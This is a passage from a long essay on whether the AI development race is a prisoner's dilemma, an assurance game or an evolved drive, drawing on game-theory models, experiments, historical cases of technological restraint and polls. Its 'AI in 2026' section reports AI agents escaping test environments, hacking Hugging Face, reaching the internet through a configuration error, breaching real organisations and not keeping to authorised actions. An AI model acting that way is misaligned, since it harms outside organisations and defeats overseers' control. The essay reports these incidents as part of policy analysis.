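The limit does not depend on how bad it is to lose, and the post treats this as an answer to Ash. This is only a partial answer, because how bad it is to lose affects how much trust each side needs. Suppose the risk is 10% and disaster is 20 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it thinks the other is more than 45% likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold rises to 71%. Fear of the rival can't turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still keep both sides building.

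Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar result for two countries. The first to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A careful country facing a fast one has a chance *x*, less than half, of coming first. If either country is fast, both lose *c*. Going fast against a careful rival then raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, the gain is 2. A shared loss below 2 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a loss above 2 makes mutual caution stable. Abraham and colleagues add that, to stay cautious, the countries would still need ways to check on each other, because a country that expects its rival to go fast will always want to go fast too.

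Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumption behind calls for the United States to race is also a reason not to race. The assumption is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival about to fall behind has reason to start a war, and losing control of such a powerful AI would be especially dangerous. They conclude that states which put survival first face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

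Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, has argued for years that people confuse what AI companies are doing with what would benefit them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares the companies to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also imagines cities hurrying to bring in wooden horses, which may be full of treasure or soldiers, before their enemies can get one. The difference between what companies do and what benefits them matters, she writes, because people use the race to justify imposing risks on everyone else and not even trying to persuade the other side to slow down. In an earlier essay for Time, she pointed out that the payoffs to the players differ from the payoffs to society, since whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter a great deal to their investors and researchers but hardly matters to most people.

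Grace's distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle which game the companies are in. Her point about investors and researchers also partly supports the other side, because a game can be a prisoner's dilemma for its players even if it is a mistake for everyone else. Someone who expects AI to bring them fame, wealth and several extra decades of life may value winning almost as much as they fear disaster.

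The players may not agree about the risk either. Suppose one lab puts the chance of disaster at 25% and its rival puts it at 1%. The rival may do best by racing whatever the other lab does. The worried lab can predict this, and since its best response to a racing rival is to race, it races too. Even if it is right about the danger, that doesn't help it much unless it can change its rival's mind.

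### The unilateralist's curse

Optimists can cause harm even when nobody is competing. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which can arise when several well-meaning people are each able to take some action alone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the action will happen even if only one of them is too optimistic.

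Suppose that releasing a certain AI model would be a mistake, and that any single lab has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If the labs' errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 41% with five labs and 65% with ten. The real figures would be lower, because labs read the same research and tend to make the same mistakes. But the risk still rises with the number of labs, even though no lab in this example is greedy or reckless. The overconfidence discussed earlier would raise each lab's 10% chance of error.

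Bostrom and his co-authors suggested that people in this position should defer more to the group, for example by acting only if most of the others would. This would not work in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player knows that everyone would do better by cooperating but still gains by defecting. It might help with AI if part of the problem is honest disagreement about risk. A lab that has decided its model is safe could ask why its competitors, with much the same evidence, think otherwise.

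### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a team would give up in a race that only one can win. Each of *n* teams has a capability set at random between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI. The probability that the AI works equals the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of disaster.

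Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If teams do not know any team's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, calculated from their formulas.

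| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information all add danger here. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, and a leader that can see a rival just behind it will cut corners to stay ahead. Occasionally, extra teams reduce the risk. When *μ* is 6 (so skill counts for much more than corner-cutting), enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

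The result about information complicates the case for labs being open with each other, which an assurance game calls for. In the model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, whereas a lab in an assurance game needs to know how careful its rivals are. Inspectors could in principle report how careful a lab is without revealing how capable it is.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting an industry's resources among more firms increases the risk, because the firms together put more into speed and less into safety. They identified a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. If real firms are in that position, their leaders could truthfully say that they expect to lose from reaching AGI and still have a reason to keep racing.

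Neither model includes natural selection. The teams differ only in luck and resources, and they calculate perfectly. They still end up in a dangerous race, which is good evidence that such a race can start without an evolved taste for danger. But Armstrong and colleagues take enmity (*e*) as given. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the danger disappears if *e* is 0, so the danger depends heavily on why people mind losing.

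### A race among labs that copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race in which selection does operate, but on developers' practices rather than on genes. Developers play in pairs and need to complete a certain number of rounds to reach "AI supremacy", which brings a prize far larger than the income from any single round. Safe developers pay for precautions each round. Unsafe ones skip them and move *s* times as fast, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. A developer that is always unsafe has a setback with probability *p*. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

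The population has 100 developers. Now and then, one compares itself with another and may adopt the other's strategy. The better the other is doing, the more likely the first is to switch. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random.

If supremacy is close, only speed and risk matter much. A pair of unsafe developers finishes *s* times as fast as a safe pair but keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *p*, so everyone does better being safe if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. Copying, however, favours safety only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. With *s* at 1.5, this gives three zones:

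- Below a 33% risk, copying leads everyone to be unsafe, and they are better off that way. Rules that enforce safety make them poorer.
- Between 33% and 78%, copying still leads everyone to be unsafe, but they would be better off safe. Regulation helps here.
- Above 78%, copying leads to safety without any rules.

When the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more, and safe developers usually do well. Han and colleagues found that regulators can then do harm by monitoring too closely, because in some conditions developers would earn more by taking slightly more risk. The middle zone grows when more than two developers compete, since a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins.

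These zones should not guide policy on extinction. The model counts only the developers' payoffs, and the worst outcome for a developer is ending up with nothing. If a setback also caused a loss ten times as large as a safe developer's earnings, being unsafe would be better for everyone only if the risk were below about 4%, instead of 33%. Han and colleagues tested setbacks that affect all the racers and found the same results for a close race, but the model still leaves out people outside the race.

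With the same payoffs, ordinary game theory shows that developing safely becomes the best reply to a rival who does the same at a risk of about 67%. From there on, the race is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, and a theorist who assumes perfectly rational developers can't easily predict which one they will reach. Han and colleagues address this by comparing how likely each practice is to take over a population that starts with the other. In their model, unsafe development is more likely to take over when the risk is between 67% and 78%. Developers who copy each other can therefore get stuck with the worse outcome, even where mutual caution would have held if they had started there.

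Later work has added more kinds of people to the model. Earlier research found that regulation works when users trust developers only after seeing that regulators are effective. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) builds on this by adding journalists who might investigate both developers and regulators. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as a decision to check an AI system less often, and warns that incentives can lead AI companies to shift increasing risk onto users. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), criticizes most models for assuming a winner-takes-all race, since shared safety testing or an agreement to share extraordinary profits could change that.

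### People and machines in the same race

Until recently, nobody had tested the model on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the leader won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

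People often chose Unsafe, even though two players who always chose Safe in a nine-round race with the 90% maximum would have earned 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each.

Contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, people were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and those who liked gambling in a separate test did not play Unsafe more. When the researchers looked for other patterns among the 338 people in their main analysis, the clearest was that people answered an Unsafe move with one of their own. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe nearly doubled if the rival had just played Unsafe. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead.

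This counts against the idea that an inherited taste for risk drives races, and in favour of the collective action account, because people responded more to their rivals than to their own taste for risk. But the researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment should be repeated. A player who lost everything harmed nobody else, which makes the game a poor guide to a shared catastrophe. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people behave without one.

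Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results and found that real players behaved in a much less orderly way than the theory predicts. The model matched people best when simulated players often switched strategy at random and success only very weakly influenced which strategies they copied.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same race. Comparing them with people might in principle show how much of the racing comes from the payoffs and how much from human nature, because language models have no ancestors who competed for mates. The comparison is limited, though, because the models learned from human writing, and in many of the tests a model could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated its payoff. The models also had no common strategy. Pham and colleagues warn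 that their results apply only to the models and instructions they tested.

### Where evolution might matter

Evolution may help explain several assumptions of the games. One is that people care about beating their rivals, apart from what they gain by it. Natural selection could have favoured this, much as it could have favoured the desire for status. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's school of public health to choose between earning $50,000 where others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income.

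Even a mild preference of this kind can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the game with payoffs of 3, −3, 2 and −2, suppose a lab also counts its lead over its rival, at a quarter of the weight it gives to its own payoff. A fast lab facing a careful one leads by 5 points, so its payoff rises from 2 to 3.25, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual caution. Any weight above one-fifth has this effect. If the leaders of AI companies care this much about rank, mutual caution would not be stable between them, even though it would leave both better off.

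But a company can also value rank for ordinary business reasons, because leading the field helps it attract the best researchers and many customers and investors. Nobody has measured whether an evolved love of rank adds anything to these reasons in AI. People also care about rank in fields that don't endanger everyone, such as banking and ballet, so caring about rank doesn't by itself explain why the AI race is dangerous.

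The games also leave trust unexplained. People tend to trust members of their own group more than outsiders, even when the groups mean almost nothing. Around 1970 Henri Tajfel divided Bristol schoolboys into two groups, supposedly by whether they preferred the paintings of Klee or Kandinsky, and let them award money to other boys. They favoured their own group, and often gave it less than they could have so that the other group would get even less. In 2014 Daniel Balliet and two colleagues combined 212 results and found that people cooperated more with their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation.

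This tendency would make sense if ancestral humans mostly dealt with people they would meet again, and if strangers were more often dangerous. It could help explain why some American executives find it easier to imagine an agreement with each other than with China. But they may also distrust China because its government is secretive and they can't inspect its laboratories. The theory also doesn't predict very well who counts as an insider. For example, Anthropic's founders had worked with the people at OpenAI, but the two companies still competed.

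Evolution adds more to the explanation of how people escape such games. Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that selection can favour helping someone who is likely to return the favour. The same logic can keep two labs careful, even in the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section. Suppose each lab stays careful as long as the other does, but moves fast in every later round if the other betrays it. Staying careful earns 3 every round, while betrayal earns 5 once and then 1 a round. Staying careful is the better choice if the chance of another round is more than one-half.

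Cooperation that depends on threats may be unusually hard to sustain in AI development, because a decisive breakthrough could make the threats useless. Abraham and colleagues modeled this as a game in which AGI might arrive in any round. They found that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is less likely to arrive soon. So if labs come to believe that AGI is near, they may stop cooperating even if they are wrong.

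People also punish cheats at their own expense. In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a game in groups of four. Each could keep money or put it into a project that benefited the whole group. Students could then pay to have a larger sum taken from another member, whom they would never meet again. More than four-fifths did so at least once, and contributions were much higher than in the rounds without punishment. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found in 2006 that people in all 15 societies they studied were willing to pay to punish unfairness, though some societies did it far more than others. This suggests that the capacity is widespread among humans but its strength depends a lot on culture.

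Reciprocity can make races worse as well as better. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's study were reciprocating when they answered an Unsafe move with another, and a lab that speeds up because a rival did is also reciprocating. Whether reciprocity preserves or undermines caution depends partly on who moves first.

### How people have solved such problems

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will each add animals until they ruin it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how such people actually behave. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents have shared their mountain pastures for centuries. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up to the pasture in summer than they can feed through the winter. Neighbours could detect violations by counting cows, and an official could fine anyone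 who broke the rule and keep half the fine.

Ostrom compared cases like this with ones that had failed and identified eight principles. Successful groups know who belongs and what they share. Their rules fit local conditions, and people who do more of the work get more of the benefit. Those who live under the rules can help change them. Somebody checks that people follow the rules, penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and there is an easy way to settle quarrels. The government lets the group run itself, and in large systems, smaller groups are nested inside bigger ones. In 2010 Michael Cox and two colleagues checked the principles against 91 later studies and found fairly good support for them.

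David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, joined Ostrom and Cox in 2013 to argue that the principles follow from evolution. Within a group, selfish members usually do better than generous ones, but a group of generous members does better than a selfish group. The principles stop people from gaining at the expense of their own group, so they can do well only if the group does. If that is right, the principles should work for schools and businesses as well as pastures. There is less evidence for this wider claim, although one American high school programme based on the principles helped struggling students.

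AI companies meet some of these conditions. The leading developers are few and know each other, and the data centres they depend on are too big to hide easily. Other conditions are harder to meet. Villagers can count a neighbour's cows, but outsiders can't see how carefully a company has tested a model. Starting with a small fine makes sense if the first offence does little damage, which may not be the case with AI. The villagers of Törbel could also see the grass thinning and adjust their rules in time, whereas a lab might get no such warning.

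In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied a danger that comes all at once. They divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group collected €120 by the end, the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, the students' risk of losing everything they had left was high, moderate or low, depending on the version of the game.

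| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Groups that reached €120 | Average money kept by someone who paid a fair share in a successful group | Average money kept by someone who paid nothing in a failed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

Students in the 10% version had good reason not to pay, so their failure is no surprise. In the 90% version, a successful group kept five times as much on average as one that gave nothing and failed, yet half the groups still fell short. This is a kind of assurance game, in which paying is worthwhile only if the others pay enough. Someone who gives €20 to a group that collects €118 has wasted it. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) simulate how strategies for this game might evolve. They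 point out that it is also hard to know when to pay, because giving early can encourage the others, but waiting lets a player see whether it is worth giving at all.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even if they came from different cultures. Communication didn't change how committed free riders behaved, but it made more public-spirited players less likely to give up when the group fell behind. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version but gave some players more money than others, and found that the players did not share the effort fairly.

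The students knew the odds and knew that €120 would prevent disaster. In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran a similar experiment in which some groups knew exactly how much they had to contribute, while others knew only a range. Most of the groups that knew the exact amount prevented disaster, and almost none of the others did. AI developers are in the same position as the second set of groups, because nobody can yet tell them how much caution would be enough.

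## If the drive is evolved, why is dangerous technology sometimes held back?

If people had evolved to build whatever they can, however dangerous, there should be no technology that they could have built, stood to gain from and left alone. There are several. The argument they count against has three steps:

1. All humans share an evolved drive to invent and build.
2. This drive is stronger than their fear of known dangers.
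3. Therefore, whatever people can build, they will build.

Taken literally, the argument fails if there is one clear case of restraint. If its defenders add "sooner or later", no case can refute it, because someone might still build the technology. But the length of the delay matters. Suppose only one laboratory in the world could break a ban, and there is a 1% chance each year that it will. The ban is sure to fail eventually, but it has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, which might be long enough to learn how to make the technology safe. If ten laboratories each had a 1% chance per year of breaking the ban, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting that long.

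The conclusion doesn't really need the first step, either. One reckless laboratory is enough, even if everyone else would happily leave the technology alone.

### Inevitability without a drive

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that incentives and physical constraints make the course of technology inevitable. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. They point out that inventors often find the same thing at the same time. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. They also list attempts at control that failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the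 designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

Simultaneous inventions show that a technology often arrives soon after it becomes possible, but this evidence leaves out technologies that nobody invented. Suleyman's list of technologies that spread has the same bias. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that people underestimate restraint because unbuilt weapons get little attention. One was a bomb planned by Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

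Some of the essay's other examples are weaker. It cites a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but historians object that the shoguns never abolished guns. It also says electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because Americans thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries may be enough to explain the loss.

Barnett and his co-authors end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", so they think people can change when a technology arrives. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can also change the order, developing some technologies before others. The most careful version of Barnett and his co-authors' claim covers only technologies that bring "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This version is much narrower than a claim about "whatever people can build", and harder to refute.

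### Five cases from biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. One of their worries was bacteria carrying genes from tumour-causing viruses, and Berg had already shelved an experiment of that kind. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the halt. It lasted about seven months, until some 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to let most of the work go ahead under safety rules.

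Governments relaxed the rules over the following years, as the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared. In the meantime, researchers who found a way around them had an advantage. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on human insulin to a high-security laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. The new company Genentech succeeded that year by using DNA assembled from chemicals, which the rules restricted less.

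Biological weapons are a harder test, because the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and most states have since joined a treaty banning such weapons, which took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

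The Soviet Union does not seem to have gained much from its biological weapons. It never used them in a major war, and it couldn't frighten anyone with weapons it denied having. The United States also gave up less than it might appear, since it had nuclear weapons and Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were much use on a battlefield. Still, it has kept to its decision for 57 years, even after learning that the Soviet Union had cheated.

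Human cloning has been a realistic prospect since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996. Many countries ban it, and nobody has shown that a cloned person exists, though a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced one. People have given up little by not cloning anyone. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and people who want children usually have better options. Barnett and colleagues call cloning an apparently genuine counterexample to their view, but reply that it would take decades to bring any competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

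Germline editing means changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Doctors already had simpler ways to stop the father from infecting them. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By 2020 at least 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though a few allowed exceptions. The restraint may not last. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and Sam Altman was among its backers.

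The most recent case concerns mirror life. The molecules of living things have a left- or right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They asked researchers not to make one. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who stopped. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so they gave up a goal they had not yet reached. After two years, it is too early to know whether others will follow them.

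### Restraint that cost a great deal

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, has looked for examples in which people gave up more by holding back. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Mirror life wouldn't count, because a mirror bacterium might kill its maker too. Restraint should be easier when a technology also threatens its maker, since people then have both fear for themselves and concern for others as reasons to hold back. The same should be true of AI for anyone who thinks it could kill everyone.

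AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three cases that Jeffrey Heninger studied:

- Geoengineering, in this case cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
- Many countries have blocked or discouraged nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
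- Researchers could have tested COVID-19 vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. They didn't try it until several vaccines had already been approved by the usual route.

For the third case, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that between 100,000 and a million lives were lost. These estimates are rough, but they illustrate that restraint can be a mistake.

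People sometimes hold back because regulators take the blame if they approve something harmful but rarely if they block something good. They also hold back to protect their reputations. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules, for example, might not have survived the scandal. But such norms can be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

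AI Impacts says its biggest doubt is about who was tempted to pursue the technologies that were held back. Pfizer, for example, could not have collected the value of all the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved. If a technology's gains are spread thinly across everybody, no single company or country has much temptation to resist. The value of AI is probably easier to capture. AI may also need stricter limits, because two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one, whereas a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world. In that case, rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

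### AI in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 after its systems got out of control. In July, its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models.

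This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its main safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

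OpenAI made a more expensive decision the same month, when it dropped the October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. OpenAI also postponed its plans to sell shares that year (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. An AI that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as moral reasons to hold the model back.

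Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly set-up tests. At the end of August it said that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But in February it had weakened its best-known commitment to restraint. According to Semafor, its new safety policy dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei's November promise to stop if nobody could build AI safely sets a condition that is much harder to meet.

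Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for a slower pace, which requires much less sacrifice than slowing down. President Trump refused. He argued that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". Companies did sign a voluntary accord with the White House on internal and external reviews.

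In February, Anthropic gave up a promise to stop alone, and in September it asked everyone to slow down together, though an inherited urge to build would have been equally strong in both months. A lab in an assurance game would behave similarly, because it wants to be careful only if its rivals are careful too. Trump also cited a rival when he refused.

### Is restraint only local, temporary or cheap?

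A defender of the inevitability argument can reply that each of these cases of restraint was local, was brief or required little sacrifice from the people involved. The table applies these three objections to each case.

| Case | Local? | Temporary? | Cheap for those who held back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes, about seven months | Fairly |
| Biological weapons | No, but the Soviet Union cheated | No, 57 years in the United States | Yes, for countries with nuclear weapons |
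| Human cloning | No | Not so far, after 30 years | Yes |
| Germline editing | No | Not so far, despite one known breach | Mostly |
| Mirror life | No | Too early to tell | Yes, so far |
| Geoengineering | No | Not so far, though research has grown | Unclear, because the gains are shared |
| Nuclear power | Yes | No, decades in some countries | No, but other fuels were available |
| Infecting volunteers with COVID-19 | No | Yes, until 2021 | Probably, for the drug companies |
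| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Yes, days or weeks | Fairly |

The objection that restraint was local is the weakest of the three, since it applies only to nuclear power and the AI pauses. The objection that restraint was temporary applies to recombinant DNA, but scientists ended that halt because they had agreed on safety rules, so its end is little evidence that people can't control themselves.

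The cases better fit the explanation that people hold back when doing so gives up little. Almost everyone who held back for decades either had a substitute or could not have kept most of the gains. None of these cases is a lasting, worldwide halt that held despite a quick and enormous reward for breaking it, the kind of reward many people expect from advanced AI. Verfassungsblog lists further differences. Restraint has been easier when a technology needed long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Several companies are developing AI, and they already have products to sell.

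But if this objection is right, the second step of the argument is wrong. If people leave a dangerous technology alone whenever they would lose little by doing so, their drive to build is not stronger than their fear of known dangers. Their choice depends on how much they would lose by holding back, and governments can change that. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that private companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the energy would be. Inspections would have made it much harder for the Soviet Union to cheat on the biological weapons treaty, which still has no inspectors.

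### Does the public want to build faster?

The argument's first step is that everyone shares the drive. Polls that ask people how fast they want AI to develop are a rough test of this. The table compares American polls from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
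|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September 2026 | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few wanted to stop it |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

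The Fox question is the most useful of these because it mentions a downside of going slowly. Even so, few people will say they are against being "careful". In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, so both parties share the worry.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one in all five. Wording still affected the results, because many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. In Pew's recent survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reported an October 2026 poll in which a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI will lead to human extinction.

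Americans' views on AI are unusual, though. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026), 85% of respondents in China but only 38% in the United States thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. These polls did not ask whether companies should race towards superhuman AI, which people could oppose while liking AI products. Still, a species-wide drive does not easily explain the gap between China and the United States, since both populations share nearly all their evolutionary history.

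CBS News found that most Americans also think the United States must develop AI, and do so faster than China. The country can't easily do that at a slower pace unless China slows down too. A drive to build is a poor description of people who would like the whole race to slow down but don't want to lose it. Many also feel they have no say. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," a Minnesota truck driver told the Los Angeles Times.

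### Why "evolved" means neither "fixed" nor "excused"

Even if people did inherit a strong urge to build, they could still hold back. Few desires can have mattered more to natural selection than the desire for sex, yet people with access to contraception routinely have sex without having children. The average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the 1960s to fewer than two and a half. Human genes barely changed in that time, but the cost of raising children, their chances of survival, women's education and the available contraception did.

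People also inherited the abilities that restraint depends on, such as imagining a disaster, making rules and punishing those who break them. Berg imagined a disaster and shelved his experiment, and the Chinese court punished He Jiankui for breaking the rules. An evolutionary account of human nature is incomplete if it includes the urge to build but leaves out these abilities.

An evolved urge also wouldn't excuse anyone who acted on it. Jealousy may have helped a man's ancestors keep their mates, but a court will still convict him if he hits a rival in a jealous rage, because he could have walked away. People usually excuse someone who didn't know what he was doing or couldn't have done otherwise. The heads of the AI companies have described the danger themselves, so they can't claim ignorance. They might say that a rival would have built the same thing anyway, but that argument doesn't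 depend on evolution. They would find it harder to say that they couldn't help it, since OpenAI chose to stop training its most capable models for 11 days.

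## Do evolutionary accounts explain the race to build AI, or only restate it?

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors examine a candidate for their profession and ask him why opium makes people sleep. He answers in comic Latin that opium has a "dormitive virtue", a sleep-inducing power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The doctors applaud and admit him.

Saying that humans build AI because they have an evolved drive to build may be the same kind of answer. If the only evidence for the drive is that humans build things, "they have a drive to build" means little more than "they build". The word "evolved" makes the answer sound more scientific, as the Latin did for the candidate, but it adds nothing until someone says what evolved and how it leads people to build AI.

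### When naming a power explains something

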